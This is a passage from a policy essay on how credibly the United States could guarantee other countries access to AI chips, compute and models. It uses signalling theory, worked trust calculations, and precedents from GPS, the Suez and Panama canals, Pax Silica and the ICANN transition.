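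Schweller answered that Jervis's argument is very hard to disprove, because after any breach Jervis can say that there would have been more breaches without the institution. As a test, he proposed that if Jervis is right, states should depart from an institution's norms less often over time, even as the leading state declines. Ikenberry (2019) reconsidered his own book in light of the Iraq War and what he called the Trump administration's "radical assault" on the postwar order. Those episodes favour Schweller, although a proper test would also require counting departures in earlier decades.

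### Rules for ordinary times and exceptions for emergencies

Strong states join institutions that appear to bind them, and weak states join even though the strong can override the institutions. Stone's *Controlling Institutions* explains both by arguing that international organisations run on two sets of procedures. Formal rules and votes spread influence among the members, while informal practice lets the most powerful members get their way when an issue matters enough to them.

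The override exists because powerful states have good alternatives to the institution. Everyone knows such a state could act alone, so others can't believe its promise to follow a rule that hurts it badly when it cares intensely about the outcome. It takes part because it can bend the rules in those cases, and the other members accept this because the formal rules give them a say the rest of the time. The arrangement lasts only if the powerful state uses the override sparingly. Stone, who defines legitimacy by voluntary participation, argues that a state that abuses the override makes the organisation less legitimate and less useful, including to that state.

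Stone's main case is the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments in financial trouble. Its executive board is weak and its management strong, which gives the United States an informal way to influence its decisions. If his model is right, countries that matter to Washington should get exceptions to the lending rules when they urgently need money. He tested this statistically using the IMF's records of the conditions it set and whether it enforced them, and he illustrated how the influence works with five crises, from Mexico in 1994–95 to Argentina in 2001. He judges that the IMF favoured American preferences so heavily that it lost much of its legitimacy in the developing world.

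The United States would have an unusually good alternative to any future compute agreement in the export law it already uses, so we should expect Washington to override the agreement when it sees an emergency. A dependent state should therefore read the emergency clause first, to find out who can declare an emergency, whether they must give reasons, and when supply resumes. An agreement without such a clause would be no stronger, because Washington would probably ignore the agreement or withdraw from it in the first serious crisis.

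### How costly gestures build trust

A dependent state does not know whether the government it relies on means to keep access open or is waiting for a chance to exploit its dependence. In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, Kydd (2000) finds that a trustworthy state can prove itself if trustworthy states are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation. It can then make a gesture that a state planning to cheat would find too risky to copy.

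*Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes 2020) presents Kydd's model as a two-round game in which two states each choose whether to cooperate, see what the other did, and choose again. A benign state gets 2 points from mutual cooperation and 1 from not cooperating when the other does. For a hostile state these payoffs are reversed. Either type loses 1 point if it cooperates and the other does not, and gets nothing if neither cooperates. Each state knows its own type but not the other's, and "trust" is the probability it assigns to the other being benign.

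The first round counts for α times as much as the second. If α is very small, a hostile state cooperates at first, because the gesture is cheap, and then exploits its partner in the second round. If α is very large and trust is low, even a benign state is afraid to cooperate. In between, only benign states cooperate in the first round, so cooperation proves good intentions. When trust, t, is below 0.5, these payoffs put that middle range at:

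2t ≤ α ≤ 2t ÷ (1 − 2t)

With trust at 0.2, the first round should count for between 0.4 and 0.67 times as much as the second. With trust at 0.1, the range is only 0.2 to 0.25. States that distrust each other deeply can still begin, but the first round has to be small, and its size has to fall within a narrow range.

Compute differs from the game because the two sides are so unequal. Kenya, for example, cannot cut the United States off from chips. Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, argues that one state has a reason to reassure another only if the second could otherwise protect itself in a way that harms the first. A dependent state protects itself mostly by hedging, which means paying for an alternative supply in case it loses access to the main one. Washington therefore has more reason to reassure India, whose purchases could support a rival supplier, than Kenya,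 whose purchases could not.

### A worked example

Suppose a dependent state thinks the dominant state is equally likely to be trustworthy or an opportunist, so its trust starts at 0.5. A trustworthy state always promises to keep access open. An opportunist makes the same promise with probability q and later cuts access anyway. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence:

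trust after the promise = 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 × q)

If the promise requires almost no sacrifice, most opportunists will make it. When q, the share of opportunists who make the promise, is 0.8, trust rises only to 0.56. If the promise requires enough sacrifice to reduce q to 0.2, trust rises to 0.83.

Now suppose that losing access would cost the dependent state 10, while hedging costs 3 and prevents the whole loss. At a trust of 0.56, the expected loss without a hedge is 0.44 × 10, or 4.4. That is more than 3, so the state hedges. At a trust of 0.83, the expected loss is 1.7, so the state does not hedge. The two options cost the same when trust is 0.7, which requires q, the probability that an opportunist makes the promise, to be about 0.43. If q is higher than that, the promise raises trust but the state still hedges.

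A more suspicious state needs a promise that is harder to fake. If its trust started at 0.3, q would have to fall below 0.18. The promise that satisfied the first state would raise its trust only to 0.68, so it would keep hedging.

States that depend on American computing power affect how much a promise of restraint reveals. In the model of *Trust, Cooperation, and the Tradeoffs of Reciprocity*, a state that readily rewards cooperation gives hostile states a strong reason to imitate it, so cooperation becomes weaker evidence of good intentions. A government that signed a large cloud contract in return for any American assurance would encourage empty assurances.

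A state may also decline to hedge because the available hedge isn't worth its cost, even if it trusts no one. If the only hedge available prevented half the loss, it would save 2.5 on average at a trust of 0.5, so the state would not pay 3 for it even if nobody had promised anything. Many buyers of American chips are probably in this position.

### Costs paid at once and costs paid on breaking a promise

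Fearon's *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997) distinguishes two ways leaders can make their word believable. They can sink costs by paying for something at the start, such as mobilising troops, or tie their hands by arranging to suffer later if they don't follow through, for example because voters would punish them. Reiter's *Introduction* (2025) traces the idea of tied hands to the economist Thomas Schelling, who used it in the 1950s to explain how the United States could make its threats to go to war believable.

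The United States could sink costs by building a data centre in Nairobi at its own expense. An opportunist, willing to cut off supply whenever it was useful, might refuse to pay for the data centre, so spending the money is evidence of good intentions. But once spent, the money does nothing to stop a later cutoff. The United States could also tie its hands by agreeing to pay compensation for every month in which it interrupted supply. This can restrain even an opportunist, because it makes a cutoff less worthwhile.

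In the worked example, a q of 0.8 left trust at 0.56 and the expected loss at 4.4. If the penalty deters a third of the opportunists who made the promise from breaking it, the expected loss falls to just under 3 and the dependent state stops hedging, although it thinks hardly better of the other's motives than before. Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, counts both mechanisms among the main ways institutions might influence states, and notes that earlier writing often confused them.

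Fearon's example of angry voters helps little here. Americans are unlikely to punish a president for breaking a promise to a Malaysian data centre, though they might punish one who seemed careless about national security. The penalty for breaking the promise would have to come from elsewhere, such as a court, a contract or lost sales.

### How hard each legal form is to undo

The same promise can take several legal forms. They are listed here roughly from the cheapest to reverse to the most expensive.

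| Form | Who can reverse it | What reversal takes |
|---|---|---|
| Statement | The president or the official who made it | Another statement, and some embarrassment |
| Licensing policy | BIS | A new policy, or stricter decisions under the old one |
| Regulation | BIS | A published rule, which can take effect before anyone comments |
| Statute | Congress and the president | A vote in both chambers and a signature, or a two-thirds vote in each to override a veto |
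| Treaty | In practice, often the president | Formal notice, and the loss of whatever the other parties gave in return |
| Transfer of the asset | The dominant state only with the new owner's consent, or by force | Buying, negotiating or seizing it back |

Turning a licensing policy into a regulation adds less assurance for chips than it would in most fields, because BIS can change its regulations without waiting for public comment. Its remote access rule took effect four days after the announcement, and it could withdraw a regulation guaranteeing access just as quickly.

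A statute is much harder to reverse, because Congress would have to act, but it is also harder to obtain. Even the Remote Access Security Act, which BIS backed, has not become law, and a bill to limit the government's power over chips would probably have fewer supporters. The political effort needed to pass such a bill would be a sunk cost in Fearon's sense, and so a sign that the promise was serious. Dependent states would still have to check the statute for a waiver clause, since Congress often lets the president set aside a statutory limit on national security grounds.

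A promise of restraint is more credible in a treaty than in a statute because breaking a treaty damages relations with every other party. Within the United States, though, leaving a treaty can be easier than repealing a law. The Senate approved the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty by the required two-thirds, but President George W. Bush withdrew from it in 2002 on six months' notice and without a Senate vote. A treaty that Congress had also written into domestic law would be safer than a treaty or a statute alone, because the president could not repeal the law by giving notice.

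A promise of restraint is most convincing when the state hands over the asset itself, provided the asset lasts. The United States handed over the Panama Canal and gave up its oversight of ICANN, which coordinates the internet's naming system, but it kept its GPS satellites and only promised to leave the signal open. Chips fall between these cases. A foreign owner with chips on its own soil can keep running them if Washington changes its mind, but the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) still claims authority over how they are used. The chips also stop being competitive for training frontier models after about four years, so without a promise about replacements, the transfer would protect the owner for only part of a decade.

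### What experiments have found

Yoder and Haynes tested Kydd's model in a laboratory by having participants play a game with the same incentives. As the model predicts, benign players recognised each other best when the first round had intermediate stakes, but the effect was much smaller than predicted. Even the most credible signals left players quite uncertain, and pairs of benign players often failed to cooperate. Low initial trust made cooperation substantially harder, whereas Kydd had argued that states could reassure each other however little trust they began with. Real governments would also have the difficulty of choosing the right stakes themselves.

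A signal's credibility also depends on the size of its cost. In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, Quek added costs paid in instalments and costs that the sender can later reduce to Fearon's two mechanisms. In his experiments, all four could make a signal more credible when costs were high, but only reducible costs did so when costs were low. This suggests that a low-cost assurance from Washington would usually add little credibility.

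People may also discount conciliatory moves. Kim's survey experiment in *Quick on the Draw* found that Americans read foreign signals with a negative bias and did not see conciliatory moves as conciliatory in proportion to their size. If officials in other countries react the same way, one cutoff like that of June 2026 could outweigh several later concessions.

All of this evidence is indirect. Laboratory players in Kydd's game face each other as equals, while most governments that buy American chips have no comparable way of hurting the United States. Stone's IMF data show when a leading state bends the rules, not how far other governments trust it. There is no direct evidence on whether restraint over a vital resource raises foreign trust, or by how much. A good study would compare how much similar countries spend on alternatives before and after a promise that covers only some of those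 countries. The November 2026 rule offers a chance to study the effect of new restrictions instead, because BIS imposed new licences on Brazil and four Southeast Asian countries but not on every comparable buyer. If spending on alternatives does not rise faster in those five countries than in comparable ones, access rules matter less to dependent states than the theory assumes.

### The case against restraint

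A dominant state gains leverage from being able to cut others off, even if it never does so. Within three days of the remote access rule's announcement, Malaysia told its data centre operators to obey it. If Washington had already promised Malaysia unconditional supply, it would have had much less to bargain with over smuggling. Using this leverage also weakens it, because each threat gives customers another reason to find a different supplier. A state therefore gives up the most when it promises restraint to customers who have no other supplier, and they are the ones who most need the promise.

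Rivals can also exploit restraint. If Washington guaranteed chips to a country that enforced its rules loosely, Chinese firms could obtain hardware there that they could not buy directly. This danger affects honest governments and makes their promises harder to interpret. Yoder points out that reassuring gestures often make the state offering them more vulnerable, so even states with good intentions hesitate. If a trustworthy state in the worked example promised only half the time, while q stayed at 0.2, trust after a promise would reach 0.71 instead of 0.83, barely enough to stop the dependent state from hedging.

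Attaching conditions, such as a duty to keep records of who uses the chips, is the obvious remedy, but it gives a dishonest government excuses. Yoder observes that states often cannot tell which issue lies behind another state's unfriendly act, and that a state with hostile aims will blame a minor one. If BIS refused a licence, citing poor record-keeping, the buyer could not easily tell whether that was the real reason. An outside body could help if Washington gave it access to the facts.

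Restraint might also fail to earn the trust that justifies it. A state that is gaining power may behave well only because others can still resist it, so its conduct today is a poor guide to its conduct later. Since the American share of new compute is rising, a foreign government could reasonably ask whether a promise made now would survive another few years of that trend. If it decided that the promise would not survive and hedged against the United States, the United States would have limited itself for nothing. This is a good reason to avoid weak promises, but also to make a binding one early, while buyers still have some ability to resist.

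The hardest objection concerns security. No government can credibly promise to keep supplying hardware to someone who is using it to prepare an attack on that government's citizens, and no president can know what threats a successor will face. Dependent states would therefore be foolish to believe an unconditional guarantee, but Washington could make narrower promises. It could promise a year's notice before it stopped selling replacement chips to a hospital network, or promise to publish its reasons within 30 days of any emergency order. Washington could still act against a military threat under either promise, and the hospitals would gain time to find another supplier.

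## Promises to keep a resource open: satellite navigation and canals

The United States has promised before to keep resources it controlled open to the world: its navigation satellites and, jointly with Panama, the Panama Canal. Britain had earlier signed a treaty to keep the Suez Canal open even in war. The canal promises were treaties, but the satellite promise was a policy that any president could reverse. Wars and changes of government have since tested these promises in ways that laboratory games cannot, although none of the promises concerned a resource quite like computing power.

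### GPS from 1983 to 2007

The Global Positioning System (GPS) is a constellation of American military satellites that broadcast precisely timed radio signals. A receiver calculates its position by comparing signals from several satellites. It sends nothing back, so the operator does not know who is using the system.

On 1 September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed into Soviet airspace, killing 269 people. Two weeks later the White House (1983) offered civilian aircraft the use of GPS from 1988, when it expected the system to be operational, though full operation came only in 1995. The offer, which a deputy press secretary read out at a daily briefing, covered only aircraft and left open how accurate the civilian signal would be and when the United States might withdraw it.

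The Pentagon then deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate through a feature called selective availability, in which the satellites added errors that only military receivers could remove. Civilians could expect a position within 100 metres of the true one, according to the US government's *Civilian Benefits of Discontinuing Selective Availability*. That was accurate enough for a ship in mid-ocean but not for a driver trying to tell which street she was on.

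President Clinton ended the degradation of civilian GPS signals at midnight on 1 May 2000, and the predicted accuracy improved to within 20 metres, but *Data From the First Week Without Selective Availability* gives an error of 2.8 metres for one receiver over the first few hours.

The United States gave up little when it stopped degrading GPS signals. Clinton (2000), in *Statement on the Decision To Stop Degrading Global Positioning System Signals*, said that he had committed the country in 1996 to stopping by 2006. Threat assessments had found that stopping early would have minimal impact on national security, and the military had shown that it could deny GPS signals in a single region instead. The US Coast Guard was also broadcasting corrections that let ships within range determine their positions to within 1 to 3 metres. By the theory of costly signals, a concession that gave up so little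 revealed little about American intentions.

The promise survived an early test on 17 September 2001, six days after the attacks on New York and Washington, when the government announced that it still had no intention of ever using selective availability again. In the same notice, reproduced on the official page *Selective Availability*, it also reminded users that GPS was "responsive to the National Command Authorities", meaning the president and the secretary of defense.

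On 18 September 2007, the government took a more durable step by deciding to buy the next generation of satellites, GPS III, without Selective Availability, according to the Commerce Department's *Selective Availability Feature Eliminated from GPS III Satellites*. A president could have reversed Clinton's decision with an order while the satellites still carried the feature, but once GPS III satellites had replaced them, he would have to have others designed, built and launched. The first GPS III satellite was not launched until 2018, however, so satellites with the feature stayed in service long after the announcement.

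Washington kept the power of regional denial, which is a more precise weapon than selective availability. Selective availability could only degrade the civilian signal worldwide, so American lorry drivers suffered the same errors as foreign armies. With regional denial, US forces can jam the civilian signal in a war zone without affecting users elsewhere, while their own receivers use a separate military signal. On 21 March 2003, as the invasion of Iraq began, the government promised not to disrupt civilian uses "outside the theater of operations", so a government that feared its own territory would become such a theatre had no reason to feel safer than before.

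### Why Europe built Galileo all the same

European officials were planning their own system before Clinton acted, but they first tried to share the American one. The European Commission's *Galileo* (1999) describes three rounds of talks in 1998 in which the Europeans sought firm guarantees against disruption and a full role in controlling the system. The Americans refused to share ownership or control of the satellites, mainly for military reasons.

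But if Europe committed itself to GPS as the global standard, Washington would consider a "statement of intent" to keep the signal free of direct charges, end selective availability and give agreed notice before any planned withdrawal. The Commission instead recommended that Europe build Galileo, a system compatible with GPS but independent of it, for €2.2 billion to €2.9 billion. About fifteen months later, Clinton ended selective availability and repeated that the signal would be free, so Europe received most of what Washington had offered without making any commitment in return.

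The EU went ahead regardless, and in March 2002 its transport ministers released €450 million for Galileo's development. A column that week in the Brussels bulletin Agence Europe quoted Romano Prodi, the Commission's president: "Europe cannot depend on the American GPS system over which it has no control." He added that the situation would have been different if the United States had suggested that Europe take part in managing GPS. If we take him at his word, Europe objected to American control, which no improvement in the signal could have changed.

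European officials gave other reasons too. Times Higher Education's *Response to US action on frequencies to be used by Galileo* (2002) reprints a note in which the Commission warned that without Galileo, Europe would lose its autonomy in defence within 20 to 30 years. The Commission also complained that an American company would sell a key component for military receivers only as part of complete receivers, at 10 to 50 times the price. The Commission expected a world market of €40 billion by 2005 and wanted European firms to have a share. Europe would also lose the radio frequencies it had applied for if it did not launch a first satellite by February 2006.

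American pressure strengthened the case for Galileo, because Washington was asking Europe to rely on GPS while making it plain that it did not want Europe to have an alternative. In December 2001 Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy defense secretary, wrote to several European defence ministers that Galileo could interfere with NATO operations, according to AFP's *US Warns EU Above Galileo's Possible Military Conflicts* (2001). The Commission replied that the letter seemed mainly intended to protect an American monopoly on secure navigation. President Chirac of France warned that Europeans risked "vassal status" if they abandoned such projects, as The Independent's *US general fuels rift over Galileo satellite* reported.

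American restraint failed to stop the largest group of dependent states from paying for an alternative, Galileo, but it may still have had some effect. Europeans kept building their transport and telephone networks around GPS, which would have been harder with a degraded signal. Galileo also had industrial backers who would have wanted it however trustworthy Washington seemed. Japan joined the United States in recognising GPS as a global standard, although it later built a small regional system too.

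Galileo's price helps explain why the United States could not talk Europe out of building it. Suppose that a lasting loss of GPS would have cost Europe €29 billion, ten times the Commission's upper estimate for building Galileo. Ignoring any revenue, Galileo was then worth building if the chance of such a loss was above 10%. Washington would have had to convince fifteen governments that the risk was lower than that for decades to come. A dominant state can discourage others from building an alternative much more easily when the alternative is expensive, as it is for compute.

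#### The agreement of 2004

Galileo was to carry an encrypted signal for governments, partly on frequencies that the United States wanted for a new military signal. Because of this overlap, American forces could not have jammed the European signal in a war zone without also disrupting their own. In January 2002 the European Commission noted that the Americans were avoiding further talks until they could see whether Galileo would go ahead. The Americans resumed negotiations after Europe funded the project.

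The two sides signed an agreement in Ireland on 26 June 2004. Negotiators separated the signals so that American forces can jam Galileo in a war zone too. In return, Europe got binding commitments, listed in the Commerce Department's *GPS-Galileo Agreement*, to consult before effectively requiring anyone to use a particular civil system and not to discriminate in trade. The agreement entered into force only on 12 December 2011, according to the United Nations' *Agreement on the promotion, provision and use of Galileo and GPS* (2004). Europe's bargaining position evidently improved once it was paying for an alternative, though the frequency dispute gave Washington its own reason to settle.

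### Suez: a treaty without an independent judge

In the Convention of Constantinople, signed on 29 October 1888, nine powers agreed that the Suez Canal would "always be free and open, in time of war as in time of peace", to merchant ships and warships of every flag. They also promised never to blockade the canal or fight in it, even if the Ottoman Empire, which was formally sovereign over Egypt, was itself at war.

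British troops had occupied Egypt since 1882, so Britain could close the canal whatever the treaty said. It signed the treaty with a reservation that the terms should not limit its freedom of action during the occupation. Britain dropped the reservation only in 1904, as part of a wider settlement with France. In return, France agreed to suspend the annual meetings at which the signatories' representatives were to check compliance.

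While Britain was at peace, it mostly kept the promise, even when this was awkward. In 1898 a Spanish squadron passed through the canal on its way to fight the United States in the Philippines, although the Egyptian authorities, under British influence, refused it coal. Part of the Russian fleet used the canal in 1904 on its way to fight Japan, Britain's ally. In 1935 and 1936 Britain let Italian troopships through to the invasion of Ethiopia while the League of Nations was imposing sanctions on Italy. Britain did this partly because of the treaty and partly because it feared war with Italy, so that case is weaker evidence that the promise itself restrained Britain.

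In October 1914, after Britain itself had gone to war, the authorities in Egypt escorted German and Austrian merchant ships that had taken refuge in the canal's ports out beyond the three-mile limit, where waiting British warships captured them. Britain then fortified the canal against an Ottoman attack and in practice kept it for its own side, as it did again in the Second World War. Britain could cite a clause allowing measures to defend Egypt, but another clause forbade such measures from obstructing free use of the canal.

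Britain kept its promise when other countries were fighting and dropped it when its own survival was at stake, as Stone's account of emergency overrides would predict. The treaty was still worth having, since the Russian fleet got through. But a country that expected to fight Britain would have been foolish to rely on it. Nobody outside British control could rule on what the defence of Egypt required.

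### Panama: giving up the canal and keeping a right to return

The United States went further in Panama by handing over the canal. On 7 September 1977 President Carter and Panama's leader, Omar Torrijos, signed two treaties. The Panama Canal Treaty set out a gradual transfer ending on 31 December 1999. A separate Neutrality Treaty, which has no end date, declared the canal permanently neutral and open to peaceful transit by the ships of all nations "on terms of entire equality". Since the transfer, only Panama may operate the canal or keep military forces and bases in the country.

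The US Senate approved each treaty by 68 votes to 32, one more than the two-thirds it needed, and attached conditions. The most important, from Senator Dennis DeConcini of Arizona, lets the United States and Panama each independently take whatever steps it thinks necessary, including military force in Panama, to reopen the canal if anyone closes it or interferes with its operations. Another provision lets American and Panamanian warships go to the head of the queue in an emergency. To calm Panamanian anger, the Senate also stated that the United States claimed no right to intervene in Panama's internal affairs.

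In December 1989 the United States invaded Panama to overthrow its ruler, Manuel Noriega, and President George H. W. Bush listed protecting the canal treaties among his aims. With its army in control of the country, the United States had an ideal opportunity to keep the canal, but it continued the transfer and completed it on schedule ten years later. This is stronger evidence of restraint than the GPS case, because the United States gave up something valuable when nobody could have forced it to.

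In his inaugural address of January 2025, President Trump said that China was operating the Panama Canal and that "we're taking it back". Two weeks earlier, he had refused to rule out military force. A Panamanian public authority runs the canal, but a Hong Kong company, CK Hutchison, ran a port at each end. In February, the State Department announced that US government ships could now pass without paying, but the canal authority denied this. In its National Defense Strategy of January 2026, the Pentagon listed the canal among the places where it would guarantee American military and commercial access.

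Panama still owns and runs the canal, so the transfer has so far withstood a US president who wanted to undo it. He had no licence to revoke or agreement to end by giving notice, and taking the canal back would have meant a war. But under pressure, Panama left China's Belt and Road investment programme and allowed American troops to train at Panamanian bases. In January 2026 its supreme court also struck down CK Hutchison's port concession, though it may well have done so on legal grounds alone. A dependent state that receives an asset outright should still expect the former owner to pressure it over how it runs the asset.

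### What Europe asked for in June 2026

The European Union has sought a promise of this kind for AI. Pax Silica, an American initiative to build AI supply chains among trusted partners, from minerals to data centres, gave it an opportunity to do so. The State Department launched the initiative in December 2025. It had eleven original signatories, according to the Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump's 'Pax Silica' needs to succeed*. Members include Australia, which has minerals, and Japan and South Korea, which make semiconductors.

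Before the EU joined, its governments wanted assurances. France in particular asked how much say the member states would have, and some governments feared that Washington would try to divide them. The Commission told them it was joining on the understanding that a joint EU-US statement of August 2025 already guaranteed Europe's access to advanced semiconductors. Agence Europe's *EU Member States set to authorise Commission to have EU join US* reports that the Commission would ask Washington to confirm this access "without any export restrictions". But in the 2025 statement, the United States promised only to try to ease chip exports once Europe had adopted matching security rules.

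Roberto Viola, the European Commission's most senior digital official, signed the Pax Silica declaration in Washington on 23 June 2026, eleven days after the order that shut down two of Anthropic's models. Reiners (2026) reports in *Washington Could Defuse Europe's "Kill Switch" Fears* that Viola's main request was a guarantee of access to chips and models, and that he did not get one. France had dropped its objections after informal assurances that members would not have to copy American export controls, for example on ASML's chipmaking machines. The declaration is not legally binding.

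Reiners thinks that Europeans exaggerate the danger. He reads the June order as a hasty response to a reported security flaw by officials who had no tool except export controls, and he points out that a government could coerce its allies in ways that hurt its own companies less. But he argues that Washington should guarantee access anyway, because fear of a cutoff pushes Europeans towards alternatives, including cheap Chinese models that they can run on their own machines. His argument about motives is persuasive, but good intentions alone would not protect a European hospital, because an accidental cutoff would interrupt its work just as a deliberate one would.

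### Helberg's case against digital sovereignty

Jacob Helberg, the American under secretary of state who designed Pax Silica, thinks countries should stop trying to own all the technology they depend on. His essay *The Digital Sovereignty Trap*, published the day Viola signed, is aimed mainly at the United Nations, which he accuses of encouraging every country to build its own computers, data and models. He argues that forty governments would then each pay for a copy of last year's technology, in markets too small to support even one, while American companies moved on to the next invention.

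He cites American experience with 5G mobile networks as proof. The United States had no large maker of the radio equipment, so its companies bought it from trusted allies and concentrated on the software and cloud services that run over the networks. He argues that members of Pax Silica should likewise each supply what they do best, and that a country would be sovereign if it could contribute to new technology, even if it could not reproduce existing technology.

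Helberg is largely right about the economics. Most countries cannot build a competitive AI industry alone, and many national projects will waste money. But specialising is safe only if the partner keeps supplying, and he does not explain why an ally should count on that. The 5G example weakens his case. American companies bought from European firms whose governments were unlikely to threaten the United States, while Washington kept out Huawei, the largest supplier, because it did not trust the Chinese government. European governments now judge American cloud providers the same way, by who could control them. Helberg's argument would be much stronger with the guarantee Viola had asked for.

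### Pledges from the cloud companies

American companies have tried to provide some of the assurance that their government has not. In April 2025 Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, promised that the company would go to court against any government order to suspend its cloud services in Europe. Microsoft later wrote this promise into its contracts with the European Commission and national governments. *Europe wants more than promises from American tech* (Edelman and Lascano Tribin, 2026) adds that if Microsoft lost in court, European partners would help keep services running, with backup copies of its code stored in Switzerland. Both authors work for Edelman, a public relations firm with a stake in how technology companies present themselves, but the details are specific enough for customers to check.

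A contractual pledge is stronger than one made in a speech because a customer can sue over it, but it binds only the company. Microsoft would probably have to obey a valid order while contesting it, unless a judge suspended the order, and American courts can review export decisions only on narrow grounds. Anthropic disagreed with the June order but shut down both models the same day.

The Swiss backup is more useful, because it could keep existing data centres working after Microsoft had lost in court. But American export law can apply to American software wherever it is stored, so an order might forbid Microsoft's partners from receiving the code or later updates. The partners would be safer if they had the code and knew how to run the service before any order arrived.

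Some arrangements come close to this. S3NS, a company controlled by the French defence group Thales, operates Google's cloud technology itself and belongs to a consortium that won one of the Commission's four contracts for sovereign cloud services. The Commission still gave a higher sovereignty rating to the three winners that use European technology. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, has acknowledged that obligations under US law would make some of the top ratings hard for American providers to reach. A harsher article in Lawfare calls the sovereign clouds of Microsoft, Amazon and Google "disingenuous". That criticism is unfair when a contract states plainly what the company will and will not do, but no company can make promises on behalf of the US government.

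### Why compute is harder to promise than GPS

A GPS signal is what economists call a non-rival good, because additional users don't weaken it for others or add to the cost of providing it. Compute is a rival good whenever the chips are busy, since the time an H100 spends running a model for a bank in Mumbai isn't available for a request from Ohio. Canals are in between. Ships normally don't get in each other's way, but when a drought forced Panama to cut the number of daily transits in 2023, one company paid nearly $4 million to move ahead in the queue.

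| | Civil GPS signal | Canal passage | AI compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does one user leave less for others? | No | When ships have to queue | Whenever capacity is full |
| Can the controlling state refuse one user? | No, but it can jam a region | Yes, it can stop a ship | Yes, it can block one company or account |
| Who else suffers if it does? | Everyone nearby, or the whole world under selective availability | Few others | Mainly the seller, unless another buyer takes the capacity |

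A promise to share compute is harder to keep than a promise to share satellite navigation. Clinton could open the full GPS signal to the world without taking anything away from Americans. If Washington promised chips to Europe during a shortage, some American companies would have to wait, and they would complain to Congress. A promise of equal treatment would not remove the problem. If Nvidia had 100,000 chips to deliver and orders for 150,000, every buyer would get two-thirds of its order.

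A promise to keep computing power available is easier to break quietly than the promise to keep GPS open, because a government can cut off one customer at a time. Selective availability degraded the civilian GPS signal for Americans as well as foreigners, so there was always a domestic lobby against it, whereas cutting off one Malaysian data centre leaves American customers unaffected. There is also no obvious equivalent of the 2007 decision to buy satellites without selective availability, because the power to refuse a particular customer comes from export licences and the provider's control of accounts. A cloud company needs that control for ordinary business, such as dealing with customers who do not pay.

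### What a promise of access would have to contain

A promise about AI would first have to list what it covers. The EU asked about semiconductors, and Washington then withdrew two models, so the list needs to include chips, rented computing and finished models. The promise must also apply to the Commerce Department's private letters to companies, or officials could break it in secret.

Any exception for emergencies needs a limit that the dominant state does not judge alone. Britain decided for itself what the defence of Egypt required, and the DeConcini condition lets the United States decide when to send troops to Panama. Washington will not let a foreign court veto a security decision, but it might accept that an emergency order lapses after 90 days unless the government shows its evidence to a small panel chosen by both sides. The panel would not need the power to overrule the order, because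 a report that it had seen no convincing evidence would help other customers judge how secure their own access was.

The notice given before withdrawing access should depend on how long a customer needs to find a replacement. The Americans were prepared to discuss notice before withdrawing GPS, and the same idea would work well for AI computing power. A company that uses a model through the internet might need a month to test another, while a national data centre that depends on new chips could need a year or more. Washington should at least promise not to put foreign orders behind American ones during a shortage.

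The June 2026 order revealed a practical problem that no legal wording would solve. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* notes that Anthropic could not verify nationality in real time. Europeans would therefore have lost access even if the EU had already held a guarantee and the Commerce Department had exempted European customers. Providers would need to know in advance which accounts the guarantee protected, and be able to keep those accounts running when they closed others. Governments and hospitals could register fairly easily, but individual users would have to give up some privacy.

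Finally, Washington has to lose something if it breaks the promise. Congress might refuse to fund compensation, so a reciprocal promise may be more realistic for Europe, which would agree to keep supplying ASML's machines as long as Washington keeps supplying chips and models. In *Forging a Pax Silica*, Leicht expects the alliance to rest on this kind of mutual leverage, and concedes that it gives allies less unconditional assurance than older alliances built on shared commitments. A reciprocal promise also wouldn't help Kenya, which has no equivalent of ASML to withhold and would have to rely on a promise that Washington made to everyone.

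## Ending government oversight of the internet's naming system

From 1998 to 2016 the US government oversaw the internet's master list of names, which every country uses. It then gave up this role without asking other governments for anything in return, so the decision applied equally to all countries. The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a private non-profit organisation that had kept the list under a government contract, now keeps it under its own rules. The case is therefore also relevant to whether other countries will trust a non-state body with this kind of power.

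### The root zone and the IANA contract

Computers on the internet find each other by number, and the Domain Name System (DNS) translates names into numbers. To find icann.org, a resolver (a machine that internet providers run for their customers) queries a root server to find out which servers handle names ending in .org. It then queries a .org server about icann.org and eventually gets an address, 192.0.43.7. Resolvers store the answers for a while, so they need the root servers only occasionally.

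The root servers use the root zone file to answer queries. This file is a database of the names and addresses of all top-level domains, such as .org, .fr and .ru. Whoever controls it can add or delete a domain, or transfer one to a different operator. If someone deleted .ru, Russia's cables and computers would still work, but people who relied on this root could no longer reach Russian sites by their .ru names once stored copies of the old records expired.

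The Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA) functions include managing the root zone. The others, according to Reed Smith's *US Government Begins Process to Give Up Control* (2014), are assigning technical parameters for internet protocols and allocating numerical addresses. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, oversaw this work. It contracted with ICANN for the IANA functions and had a separate agreement with Verisign, an American company, for related work on the root zone. ICANN prepared each change to the root zone file, NTIA approved it, and Verisign implemented it. NTIA described its role as "procedural".

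The government's main leverage over ICANN was its power to replace it. *ICANN and Antitrust* (2001) notes that the Commerce Department could end ICANN's role in managing names with 120 days' notice. Because it could lose its main job so quickly, ICANN had good reason to listen to officials even when they gave no formal order. Stone found the same kind of informal influence at the IMF. Best Bits, a coalition of civil society groups, granted that Washington had not been particularly "hands-on" but objected to any single government having the role.

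The legal basis for that role was weaker than the contract suggests. *ICANN as Regulator* (2001) calls the government's original authority over the DNS "murky and contested". In practice, Washington controlled the root because Network Solutions, which ran the primary root server, followed the government's instructions, and the operators of the other root servers copied the primary one. They had no duty to copy it, but did so because two conflicting lists would have sent people to different places for the same name.

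### Why the United States held on

The US government promised from the start to end its oversight of the naming system. In a policy statement of 10 June 1998, the Commerce Department committed to a transition that would let the private sector lead. The Clinton administration did not want national regulators or the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecommunications, to run the internet. But the promise had no date and no penalty for breaking it, and the government took eighteen years to carry it out.

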